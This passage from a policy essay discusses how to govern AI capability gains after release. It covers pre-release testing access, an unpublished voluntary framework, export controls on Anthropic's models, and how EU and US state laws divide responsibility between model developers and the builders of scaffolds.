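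Thirty days is much longer than the week or less that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the NSA presumably has skilled hackers to run the tests. Together, these could greatly reduce how much testing underestimates what a model can do at the time. They would not address capability gains after release, because the order contains no procedure for models already on the market. The order lets the agencies measure any AI model, released or not, but its steps for developers concern models "under development". It also doesn't mention modified versions, scaffolds or open weights.

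The voluntary framework might cover some of this, but the public can't check. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* reports that only participating companies know the details. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unresolved which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question affects re-testing because AISI, one of the bodies best equipped to do it, is a British government body. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, The Information reported.

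In the Center for American Progress article, Conner argues that the system is voluntary in name only. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline came only ten days after the president signed it, and OpenAI widened its limited launch of GPT-5.6 only after the government approved in July. Conner thinks a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic can hardly refuse.

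Just Security, a legal publication, argues that this power may be limited because the order cites no statute that would support a mandatory permit, and courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one without such backing. Even so, a company may prefer accepting a delay to spending months in court over a product that rivals will soon overtake.

The export-control order against Anthropic matters more for gains after release than the 30 days of access, because it applied to models already on the market. But no published rule specifies what kind of discovery would lead to such an order, whether a stronger scaffold would be enough, or what evidence a developer could offer in reply. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Using that power would still depend on someone noticing the gain, and no federal rule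 published so far makes anyone responsible for doing so.

### Who should answer for an enhancement

The European and state laws place nearly all responsibility on the company that trained the model. There is a good case for this, because the developer has the weights, the original test results, the model's unedited reasoning and a version that doesn't refuse requests. A re-test by anyone else would be more expensive and less informative. If the model is hosted, the developer can also block a dangerous scaffold for every user at once. The Commission's guidelines similarly give model providers "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain".

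Developers can reply that they don't know the finished system. A company that connects a model to laboratory robots or a bank's payment system decides which tools the resulting agent can use, what it may do without approval and who gives it instructions. The developer sees only the requests that reach its servers, and sees nothing if it has published the weights. If the law made developers responsible for everything that others build with their models, they might ban scaffolds they don't understand, most of which are harmless.

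Under New York's act, a large developer may defend itself by asserting that another person or factor is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk. But the act does not require scaffold builders to assess anything, so a developer could blame a builder who had broken none of the act's rules. Other law, such as ordinary negligence, might still apply to the builder, but a lawsuit would come only after someone had been hurt.

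Giving builders the same duties as developers would be a poor solution. A five-person firm that makes scheduling software can't run a biology evaluation, and it would be unwise to have thousands of firms collect hazardous test questions to comply. The cost would also fall mostly on harmless work. Rerunning AISI's 71 hacking exercises costs about $3,500 in computing. If 10,000 businesses had to do so after customising a model, they would spend about $35 million on computing alone, though few of them would have changed the model's hacking ability.

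Lowering the Commission's one-third threshold would have the same effect. A threshold of 0.05% would cover the verifier, but it would also cover a great many companies that had fine-tuned a model on their own customer letters, and it still wouldn't cover any scaffolds.

Legal duties would be better divided by what each side knows and controls. The law could require builders in dangerous fields, such as automated hacking, to tell the model's developer when their scaffold sharply raises performance, and could then require the developer to re-test the model. The builder already has the score, so reporting it takes little effort. The duty should depend on the field, not on whether the builder has measured a gain, because otherwise a builder could avoid it by never running the test. Criminals would ignore the rule, but it would reach the security companies and universities that publish many of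 the strongest scaffolds.

This division only partly works for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw the weights. A legal duty on the developer therefore has most effect before publication, when it can still require a wide safety margin or stop the release. The EU's Code asks for a margin that allows for later gains, but neither state law mentions one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.
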